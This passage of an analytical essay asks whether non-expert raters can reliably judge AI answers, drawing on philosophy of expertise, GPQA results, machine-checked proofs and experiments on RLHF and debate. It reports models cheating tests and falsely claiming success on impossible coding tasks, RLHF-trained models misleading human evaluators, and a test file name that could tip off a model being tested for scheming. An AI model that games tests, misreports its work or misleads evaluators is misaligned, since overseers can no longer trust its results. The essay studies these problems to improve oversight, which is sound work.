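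Sinha and Pandey also sorted the bookkeepers by whether at least 85% of their corrections had survived, which guaranteed a large gap between the "experts", whose corrections survived 99.2% of the time, and an "overconfident" group, whose corrections survived only 5.2% of the time. Nearly 99% of all corrections survived, so the overconfident group can have made only a small share of them. Sinha and Pandey inferred confidence from signs such as how fast people worked and how rarely they changed their own decisions, without asking anyone how confident they were. The same signs could also mean that someone was bored. Both authors are affiliated with Docyt, an accounting software company, so independent researchers should repeat the analysis before anyone relies on it.

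The company's bookkeepers didn't learn from their ordinary work whether their decisions had been right. Sinha and Pandey cite the experiments on confidence training as a reason to think regular feedback might help even though time on the job had not.

Their result doesn't contradict the improvement among DeepMind's raters, who were new to their task and had much more room to improve. To find out whether its own raters are learning, a developer could mix in hidden test answers with known verdicts from the first day and compare each rater's later results with their earlier ones. This would distinguish improvement from a rise in the average caused by weaker raters leaving, though the test answers would have to stay equally difficult over time.

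## The argument that judging requires the knowledge being judged

History students can learn to mark a 16-year-old's English essay because they can understand it. But a very old argument concludes that no training in judgement will help a rater who can't follow an answer at all.

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Critias claims that temperance is knowledge of what one knows and doesn't know, which is close to what psychologists now call metacognition. Socrates asks what good this knowledge would do by itself. People know about health through medicine, and about building through the builder's art. Someone who understood only what knowledge is might recognise that a doctor knew something, but not what it was. To test the doctor, they would have to check whether his statements about health and disease were true and his treatments right, which only another doctor could do.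 So they couldn't tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

Socrates then suggests a more modest benefit, that people with this knowledge learn other subjects more easily and are better at questioning others about subjects they have learned themselves. The programming students who improved after learning to keep track of their own understanding fit this description, since they were also taught programming.

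Applied to raters, the argument runs as follows:

1. A verdict on an answer rests either on its content or on signs outside the content, such as who wrote it or who agrees with it.
2. Finding errors in the content takes domain knowledge.
3. Signs outside the content are unreliable when the producer gains by seeming right.
4. So without domain knowledge, no training in judging skills makes a verdict reliable.

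A rater can hardly avoid judging by either content or outside signs, because anything that isn't content counts as an outside sign. But the argument's claims about each have exceptions.

### Errors that anyone can find

Some errors in content take little or no domain knowledge to find.

| Error | What a non-expert can do | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| The answer contradicts itself. | Compare the two statements | Mistakes that are consistent with each other |
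| A quotation doesn't match its source. | Look it up | Accurate quotations that don't support the claim |
| A program fails a test. | Run the test | Faults that no test covers |
| A formal proof contains a gap. | Run a proof checker | A valid proof of the wrong statement |

An answer can also contradict a fact that it doesn't mention. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked several chatbots to write up an invented discovery by LIGO, an American observatory that detects gravitational waves, of a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Neutron stars can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two chatbots pointed this out. None pointed out that LIGO couldn't have detected such a heavy system. A layperson reading the resulting papers would have had no reason to object to either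 mass.

All four checks are better at showing that an answer is wrong than that it is right. A single mismatch is enough to reject a quotation, but a program that passes ten tests may fail the eleventh. A model can even write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results without doing the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. The rates are probably much lower in ordinary work, because these tasks leave no honest way to succeed. But a non-programmer who sees only that every test passed can't tell whether the model cheated.

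### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics offers the best hope of accepting an answer without understanding it. In a proof assistant such as Lean, mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. Barring a bug in the kernel, a proof that passes is valid, so someone who knows no mathematics can rely on a thousand-page proof even if it came from a model they distrust.

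However, the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Suppose a mathematician asks a model to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. A correct formal version would be "For every number n, there is a number p such that p is prime *and* p is greater than n." The model instead writes "For every number n, there is a number p such that *if* p is prime, then p is greater than n." In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever the part after "if" is false, so p = 4 works for every n because 4 isn't prime. The proof takes a line or two and the kernel correctly accepts it, but it doesn't show anything about how many primes there are.

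Someone therefore has to read the formal statement, along with every definition it relies on, and confirm that it matches what the mathematician wanted to prove. They should also look at the list of axioms the proof uses, in case the model has assumed the result. This requires knowing both the mathematics and the formal language, though it is usually far less work than checking the proof by hand. The statement about primes is one line long, but a result in a specialised field may depend on dozens of definitions, and a small mistake in one could make the theorem trivial.

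A proof checker thus reduces how much an expert has to read, but does not replace the expert. It also cannot check most of what raters judge. For example, nobody can state "the side effects were minor" in Lean in a way that lets the kernel determine whether it is true.

### Choosing between experts

A rater who can't judge the content has to rely on outside signs, and some of these are plainly weak. Collins and colleagues set up two versions of ChatGPT, gave each ten papers from viXra, an online repository of fringe science, and told it to treat them as authoritative. One version answered questions about gravitational waves and the other about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists can measure this constant but can't derive it from theory. The second version's answer was that the constant could be derived in many ways, for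 example from how spheres pack together, and it listed researchers and dates under numbered headings.

Two physicists scored the fringe answers about 0 to 2 out of 10 and ordinary ChatGPT's answers 6 to 10. The paper's other three authors say they couldn't have told the difference without the physicists' help. They didn't test any lay readers, though, and someone who searched for the researchers' names might well have found the papers on viXra.

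In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that laypeople need expertise to use any of this evidence in the cases where they most need help. His examples are mostly long-running public disputes, such as climate change, in which one side has learned to imitate genuine experts. A model trained on raters' approval may have learned to imitate them in every subject, and Jiaxin Wen and colleagues have found that such training can make wrong answers more convincing.

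If one expert in a debate rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, Goldman regards this as some evidence that the first knows more, even if the layperson can't assess the rebuttals. He puts much less weight on speed and smoothness, which coaching can produce. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to look better than real experts who lack their skill. A chatbot can produce a smooth rebuttal of almost anything in seconds, so its replies are weak evidence of knowledge. A debate between two copies of one model is more promising, because both sides are equally skilled at debating. If only one copy can answer the objections, it probably has the case that is easier to argue in front of a layperson, though that isn't always the true one.

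Agreement from other experts is worth something only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let X mean that one expert endorses a claim H, and Y that a second expert does too. The strength of their combined evidence is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

If the second expert is equally likely to agree with the first whether H is true or false, the second fraction is 1 and the second expert's agreement adds no evidence for H. The same is true of a guru's blind followers, however many there are.

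Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. If one model answers "yes", the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. If both answer "yes" and their errors are independent, the odds are 16 to 1, a 94% chance. But models often share training data and methods. Suppose that when the first is right, the second agrees 90% of the time, and that when the first is wrong, the second makes the same mistake 60% of the time. The second model is still right 80% of the time overall, but its agreement raises the odds only to 4 × 0.9/0.6, or 6 to 1. That is an 86% chance, not much better than the 80% for one model alone.

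*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that shared weights, data and training may make the work of AI systems more closely correlated than that of people, but doesn't measure by how much. Raters can't easily estimate the correlation either. Levy points out that even genuine scientists depend on one another in ways that only someone in the field can assess. Raters can more easily use disagreement between models. The two models in the example would disagree on 16% of the questions, and a rater could pass those to an expert.

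In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about experts who aren't independent doesn't hold in general. It might fail, for example, when a follower has chosen their guru carefully from among many, because the follower's agreement is then some evidence that the guru is reliable.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since established experts award them. A model's nearest equivalent is its score on an exam or benchmark. The score is weaker evidence of expertise for a model than for a person, who has usually also learned a great deal that the exam assumes but doesn't test. The questions may also have been in the model's training data. Levy adds that a layperson then has to decide which examiners to trust.

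Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors. A model has no financial interest in its answers, but its training may have favoured answers that please people. This gives a rater reason for caution but doesn't help them decide which answers to reject, because the same training produced both the right answers and the wrong ones. Rival models probably have a similar bias, and Goldman warns that laypeople face the same problem when a whole field is biased.

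Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. A layperson can therefore recognise, without learning any astronomy, that astronomers know something. Likewise, Plato's layperson could have checked whether the doctor's patients recovered, and compared them with patients the doctor hadn't treated.

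A track record is easier to collect for an AI than for a person, because a developer can give the same model thousands of questions with known answers. But somebody has to know those answers, and the record may not apply to harder questions or to the next version of the model. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new pads work well, you know he is good at replacing brake pads, but you don't know whether the old ones needed replacing. A track record also describes the model's overall accuracy, so it doesn't help a rater tell which answers are wrong.

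Levy concludes that people can use Goldman's evidence only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. This limit is a serious problem for a citizen who doesn't know which scientists to believe, but less so for a rater whose employer has hired competent experts and tested the model against their answers.

### Learning to judge without learning to practise

Music critics judge pianists they could not match, so judging may require a kind of knowledge that people can acquire without learning to do the work. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this *interactional expertise*, which is fluency in the language specialists use with each other, acquired by spending time talking with them. They call the ability to do the specialists' work *contributory expertise*.

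*Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on an earlier book of theirs, also lists weaker kinds of expertise. Beer-mat knowledge is a bare fact, such as how a bishop moves in chess. Popular understanding goes deeper but works only for settled science. Primary source knowledge comes from reading a field's own literature, but the reader may not know which parts specialists consider important. A rater who researches an answer online will rarely get beyond primary source knowledge, which may help explain why skilled non-experts with internet access did badly on GPQA, a test of very difficult science questions.

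The sociologist Harry Collins began an intensive study of gravitational-wave physicists in the mid-1990s. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, about whether its detectors would work. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the necessary noise level, and that the 4-kilometre detectors would gain the rest of their sensitivity from their length. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique for getting more light into the detector. It hadn't, though the full-sized detectors would need it. Collins asked whether the new set-up could have its own sources of noise. Barish replied, "Of course," but added that this would be a technical problem, not a fundamental one.

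Although Collins could not build a detector, he had found an assumption that the argument depended on, much as a good rater might. But he had help from the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist. When he later tried to work out principles of data analysis for himself, he ended up disagreeing with the physicists, and he and Evans now call the attempt "futile and, perhaps, misguided".

After nearly a decade of immersion in the field, Collins passed a test in which judges tried to tell his answers from those of a gravitational-wave physicist. The test excluded mathematical questions, and the researchers edited the answers to remove clues from his style. Collins also wrote the request about the impossible neutron star that most of the chatbots failed to question. He is one of the three authors who say they couldn't have spotted the fringe answers unaided, though the answers about gravitational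 waves probably would not have fooled him.

Ten years is too long for a training course. Collins and Evans call such a test a very demanding standard and say that people can have interactional expertise without passing it. According to *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), scientists rely on this expertise in peer review and in projects that span several fields. But an *American Scientist* review of Collins and Evans's book objects that they don't explain how much expertise is enough for a particular decision. Nobody seems to know whether a rater would need a month or several years.

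Interactional expertise is a form of domain knowledge, so Collins's success supports the claim that finding errors takes such knowledge. It also shows that judging can take less knowledge than producing. Levy similarly concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out, because the person choosing can build on whatever the experts agree about.

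### Is checking easier than producing?

Someone who tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to discover that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but only one multiplication to check it. Many proposals for supervising AI depend on the hope that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one.

In this example, though, checking takes less work but requires the same knowledge of arithmetic. Some claims are also harder to check than to make. A programmer can write a program in an afternoon and call it secure, but a checker has to consider every way somebody might attack it.

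In debates about having AI systems do AI alignment research, some researchers compare the people in charge to a client who hires an expert in a field the client doesn't understand. The client may ask for something impossible, misunderstand the reply, or hire a confident fraud. The client also may not realise that anything has gone wrong, in which case they can't improve by trial and error. Better interfaces help only if their designers understand the field. These researchers therefore think the client's ignorance is the main limit on what the client can safely hand over, and that the best remedy is for the client to learn more about the field, since even partial knowledge should help.

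Others reply that people can usually understand an idea more easily than they can invent it. If this were false, someone who had solved the alignment problem would be no more persuasive than someone who hadn't. Non-experts also often work productively with experts. And if people are too ignorant to recognise a good solution from an AI, they may be too ignorant to find or recognise one themselves, so the objection applies equally to leaving the research to people.

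These are good replies to the claim that handing over research is hopeless, but they are less reassuring about raters with no background in the subject. New scientific ideas gain acceptance mainly because other scientists find them persuasive, and homeowners can work with plumbers partly because they can see whether the leak has stopped. Some of those who hope to automate alignment research also say that people should do such research now, partly to prepare to supervise the AI systems later. They therefore accept that judging the work takes knowledge of the field.

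### The errors that training leaves behind

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* explains why the problem may get worse as models improve. It distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while deciding what a research paper implies is a fuzzy one. Some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, are still easy to judge. The paper is mainly concerned with fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. Experts can make such errors too. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds.

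Developers train models to avoid the errors that raters notice, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones they miss. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and raters notice 80 of them. Training removes nine-tenths of the errors that raters notice and none of the others, leaving 8 that they notice and 20 that they don't. The model now makes 72% fewer errors, but raters notice only 29% of those that remain, down from 80%, although their skills haven't changed.

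As with online research, finding no errors in an answer is weaker evidence that it is right when the rater would miss most errors. Finding none multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 5 if the rater catches 80% of errors, but by only 1.4 if they catch 29%. A rater who learned what share of errors they catch by practising on an older model's answers would therefore be far too confident in a newer model's answers.

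AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. The paper gives a hypothetical example in which an AI doing research writes a test for whether another model is secretly scheming, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who knew about this risk could easily fix it, but reviewers may not check for it because a human researcher would be unlikely to make the mistake.

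The paper recommends selecting and training judges carefully and designing better interfaces, but calls these measures "likely to be insufficient" because human judgement is fundamentally limited. It argues for this claim without testing it in an experiment on trained judges. Scalable oversight methods that break a hard question into parts help if each part is easier to judge, but some parts will still require expert judgement, and nobody knows how often the parts will be easy enough for non-experts.

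### The conclusion that survives

The claim that no training can make a non-expert's verdict reliable is too strong. Non-experts can reliably reject answers that contain contradictions, false quotations or failed tests, and training can teach them to look for these flaws. They can also accept an answer when someone else has supplied the missing knowledge, as when a mathematician has read the formal statement of a machine-checked proof.

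The argument is much stronger when limited to errors that only domain knowledge would reveal. If no test, source or expert available to the rater exposes such an error, training in planning, monitoring and revising won't enable the rater to find it. At best, the rater will recognise that they can't judge the answer and pass it on. A rater who has learned part of a subject will miss fewer of these errors than one who has learned none of it. The argument can't establish what share of a model's errors are of this kind, but that share probably grows as developers train away the errors that raters can see.

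## Experiments in which non-experts judged answers beyond their knowledge

A rater who lacks domain knowledge may miss an error for another reason, such as running out of time, being unable to see the source, or checking the wrong things. To find out how much the missing knowledge matters, researchers need experiments in which people had enough time, access and skill and still failed.

### Questions that web searches don't answer

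The closest test is GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it has 448 questions with four options each. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions and tried to make the answers impossible to find on the web. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled non-experts got 34%, although they could use any website and spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question.

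Random guessing gives 25%. If people answer the questions they can solve and guess the rest, the non-experts could solve only 12% of the questions, since 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34. The same calculation gives 53% for the experts. These estimates are crude because people do worse than chance when they fall for a tempting wrong option, and better than chance when they can rule out an option.

Haste probably doesn't explain the non-experts' errors, since half an hour is a long time for one multiple-choice question. Some of them may have searched badly, but the question writers had tried to write questions that even good searches wouldn't help answer. The most plausible cause is that the non-experts lacked the necessary knowledge.

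The 34% comes from non-experts choosing answers themselves, so it doesn't measure how well people judge a model's answers. A rater usually sees the model's reasoning, which may contain a mistake they can catch or an argument that misleads them. The questions are also unusually hard to research. The raters in Google DeepMind's study, who could search the web too, correctly judged 75% to 83% of sentences from a chatbot's answers to ordinary users.

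Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how good non-experts are. Suppose three non-experts answer every question in a large set, and each has a 40% chance of being right on each question. On 65% of the questions, at most one of them will be right. If a researcher keeps only those questions, the three will average 22%, because the researcher has removed the questions on which they happened to do well. Three new people of the same ability would average 40% on the same questions.

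The experts' results on Diamond are no more informative, because the selection rule guarantees that the two checkers scored 100%. The *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gives 65% and 34% as the human scores on Diamond, but these figures come from the full set.

Models now answer almost every question on GPQA Diamond correctly. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis had measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Vals AI, which also tests models, listed a top score of 95.45% on 1 September in *GPQA Diamond* (2026) and has since archived the test. At 96.3%, Astra got about seven of the 198 questions wrong, so a non-expert would find it very hard to do better than accepting all of its answers.

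Some of the seven may not be mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used patterns in different models' responses to look for test questions whose official answers might be wrong. It flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed. On these, weaker models seemed to answer almost at random, while stronger models tended to choose the same option, which the answer key marks as wrong. Either the stronger models make the same mistake or the key is wrong. The auditors treated GPQA's key as correct because non-experts can't reliably settle such disputes.

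Non-experts can also choose poor sources before they start checking an answer. *SuperGPQA* (2025) describes how researchers collected questions for a test covering 285 graduate subjects. When crowd workers suggested sources, experts always judged the resulting questions too easy or unreliable, so the researchers let only experts choose the sources. Even some of the experts trusted exercise websites too much at first. A rater who researches a model's answer must also choose sources, and may pick one that a specialist would dismiss.

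### Three minutes to judge an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers from small language models before and after the models were trained on a stand-in for human approval. Lack of domain knowledge was much less of an obstacle in this experiment, which is the best known on how training a model affects the people who judge it.

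In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test inputs.

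The reading task had two versions, one with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbots' answers.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6 points | 43%, 59% | 41%, 65% |
| Reading, general reward | 9 points | 41%, 48% | 47%, 70% |
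| Code | 14 points | 31%, 46% | 30%, 48% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers than before, even though the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward, they made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as defending option A but concluding in favour of option B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. A rater who relied on spotting contradictions would therefore have caught fewer errors.

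Something similar happened with code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, without large numbers or complicated text. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set, but programs like it often failed the evaluator's first test.

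Time was almost certainly the main limit in the reading task. Reading 3,800 words at 250 words a minute takes about 15 minutes, but the evaluators had only three minutes and used all of them. The questions required no specialist knowledge, and the answer key came from readers who had no time limit.

The programmers were also short of time, since they used about nine of their ten minutes, but their testing method was a problem too. Trying a very large number takes a minute or two and might catch an error that five simple tests would miss. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or compare evaluators of different ability, so we don't know how much of the failure was due to lack of time and how much to poor testing.

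Later work has cast doubt on the training half of the experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the reading passages short during training. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could earn more reward only by making its answers sound correct.

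Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept their other changes, the model did barely better than guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't rerun the other two versions or the human part of the experiment. They accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people.

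This leaves much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but how a model learned to write wrong answers matters little to the person rating them. The evaluators had the passage on the screen and three minutes to use it, and they still accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers.

### Laypeople, doctors and AI answers

Medicine is a more direct test of domain knowledge, because people without medical training read AI-written health advice every day. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants couldn't tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and they rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors'. The average ratings for the inaccurate answers were slightly higher, though this could be chance.

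In *AI-assisted decision-making in mild traumatic brain injury*, four emergency medicine specialists rated ChatGPT's answers to 17 cases of mild head injury. Five of the answers contained critical errors. The specialists rated these five about two points lower for scientific adequacy than the other twelve, but found them almost as easy to understand. Ease of understanding is one of the few qualities a layperson can judge, and here it barely differed between the two groups of answers. However, the study could have missed a moderate difference because only five answers had critical errors. The lower ratings for scientific adequacy would also be unsurprising if the same specialists had identified the errors.

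Researchers often ask non-experts for their impressions of an answer and have experts check whether it is correct. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review, found that patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers, while several studies relied on clinicians to check whether the answers were correct and safe. The clinicians generally found no major harmful errors, although doctors in one study thought a few answers could do harm.

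These results suggest that laypeople overlook errors that specialists see, but they don't show how many. Rating how trustworthy an answer seems is also different from searching it for mistakes, and people who knew that some answers were wrong might have read them more sceptically. Few studies seem to have compared the two groups directly by giving them the same answers and counting the errors each group found and the correct statements each group rejected.

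*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) already provides material for an experiment with non-expert raters. It is a collection of answers in which experts marked the errors. It includes 212 answers about surgery and 40 about American contract and evidence law, with experts' verdicts on individual sentences. The researchers used the collection to test AI models, but it would work equally well for testing people.

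It would also let experimenters check whether a rater who rejected an answer had found the actual flaw. Rater C, in the earlier example, rejected 12 of 20 wrong answers but also 25% of the right ones. If C made groundless objections to wrong answers at the same rate, about five of the 12 correct rejections had nothing to do with the real error. Some arguments in the code collection correctly call a program right or wrong but fail to identify its actual errors. A rater who judges this way can score well only while wrong answers look suspicious.

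### What a second expert can supply

Non-experts might not need to find errors themselves if someone else points them out. In a debate, each side has a reason to point out the other's errors. This method depends on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 19 people, most of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Both could read the whole story and show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and ended the debate when ready to decide.

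In a comparison condition, the judge talked to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to one adviser. Debates were also shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. In about half of the mistakes after talking to one adviser, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence that the adviser was hiding. In a debate, an opponent would have had every reason to reveal it.

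The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right 78% of the time after its debates and 80% when it was the only adviser. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer, and judges were right more often then (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Recchia and colleagues report in their paper on confirmation bias that Akbir Khan and colleagues later found that judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. A single adviser may therefore become more dangerous as models improve, which strengthens the case for adding an opponent.

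Better judging would have helped too. In a third of the mistakes after debates between people, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. That is about eight of the roughly 24 mistakes in 154 debates. If one more round had corrected all eight, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 89%. It would be easy to teach judges not to stop right after changing their minds, or the software could prevent it.

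Some judges may have been better than others. The top two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. But someone with an 84% chance of being right each time has a 4% chance of getting 18 in a row, so with this many judges, luck could explain some of the difference.

### A missing text and missing understanding

The judges in these debates could understand the stories but hadn't read them, so a genuine quotation could supply the information they lacked. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold when experts also know more or reason better than the judge.

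A quotation helps a rater much less if the rater can't interpret it. In the drug-trial example, the rater can already see that 120 patients on the drug had raised potassium. One debater might warn that too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the other might reply that the rise was small and that doctors monitor such patients anyway. The rater understands both claims but can't tell which matters more.

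A debater can supply some missing knowledge by quoting it, such as a guideline that states the potassium level at which doctors should stop the drug. The opponent might then say that the guideline is for healthier patients, and the rater would need another source to settle that. A few quotations may supply everything the rater was missing. But if every quotation raises a new question that only someone with medical training could answer, the rater is being asked to learn medicine during the debate.

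*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which debate helped judges when the debaters could see a text that the judges couldn't. Without such a text, judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered the questions directly, but this result comes from a study with AI judges.

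Carro and colleagues then tested debate on people, using little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

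With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues regard this as support for using debate to help people oversee AI.

The result is more modest than it sounds, because there were only two options and a group that starts at 41% can get back to 50% by answering again at random. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people, which puts the final accuracy between about 47% and 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. The group with one adviser finished nine points lower, but a gap of that size between such small groups could easily be due to chance.

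The judges' confidence was a more useful guide to whether they were right. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, people were right 61% of the time after reading a debate. Of the verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, but these made up only 28% of the total.

Combining several judges' verdicts raised accuracy to 62.5% with a simple vote and 65.3% with a vote weighted by judges' confidence. The weighted vote had also been about three points ahead before the debate, so both methods gained 19 points. Letting judges discuss the question with each other after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

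Judges' prior beliefs may affect how much they learn from a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with a debate between AI systems than with a single AI adviser. Those with mainstream beliefs benefited most. If debate mainly helps people already inclined towards the truth, it is less useful for correcting a misconception that most raters share.

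### Sorting the failures

People in these experiments failed for different reasons, and a course in judging skills would help with some much more than others.

| What people lacked | Clearest case | What would supply it | What training could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Readers with three minutes for a long passage | More time | Deciding which part to read first |
| Access | Debate judges who hadn't read the story | The story, or quotations from it | Asking for the exact words |
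| Method | Programmers who wrote only simple tests | A better way of testing | Most of what is needed |
| Domain knowledge | Non-experts answering GPQA questions | An expert, or study of the subject | Recognising questions to pass on |

Training helps most when people use a poor method but already know enough to use a better one. For example, programmers can learn to test extreme inputs, and debate judges can learn to wait for a reply before deciding.

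Lack of time and lack of access are mostly problems for the developer to fix. A trained reader would use three minutes better, perhaps by searching the passage for the words the model quotes, but still couldn't read the whole passage. Training also doesn't give raters access to a document they aren't allowed to see.

Skilled non-experts given half an hour and web access still got about two-thirds of the GPQA questions wrong. Training them to plan, monitor and revise their work would not have taught them the chemistry they lacked. At most, it would have helped them notice which questions they couldn't answer.

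Most mistakes raters make probably have more than one cause. A developer can separate the causes by giving raters answers with known errors and removing one obstacle at a time. One group would get more time, a second would also get the sources, and a third would also learn a better method. Errors that specialists find but every group misses need domain knowledge.

Giving raters more time can backfire if they lack the knowledge to use it. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in the wrong ones.
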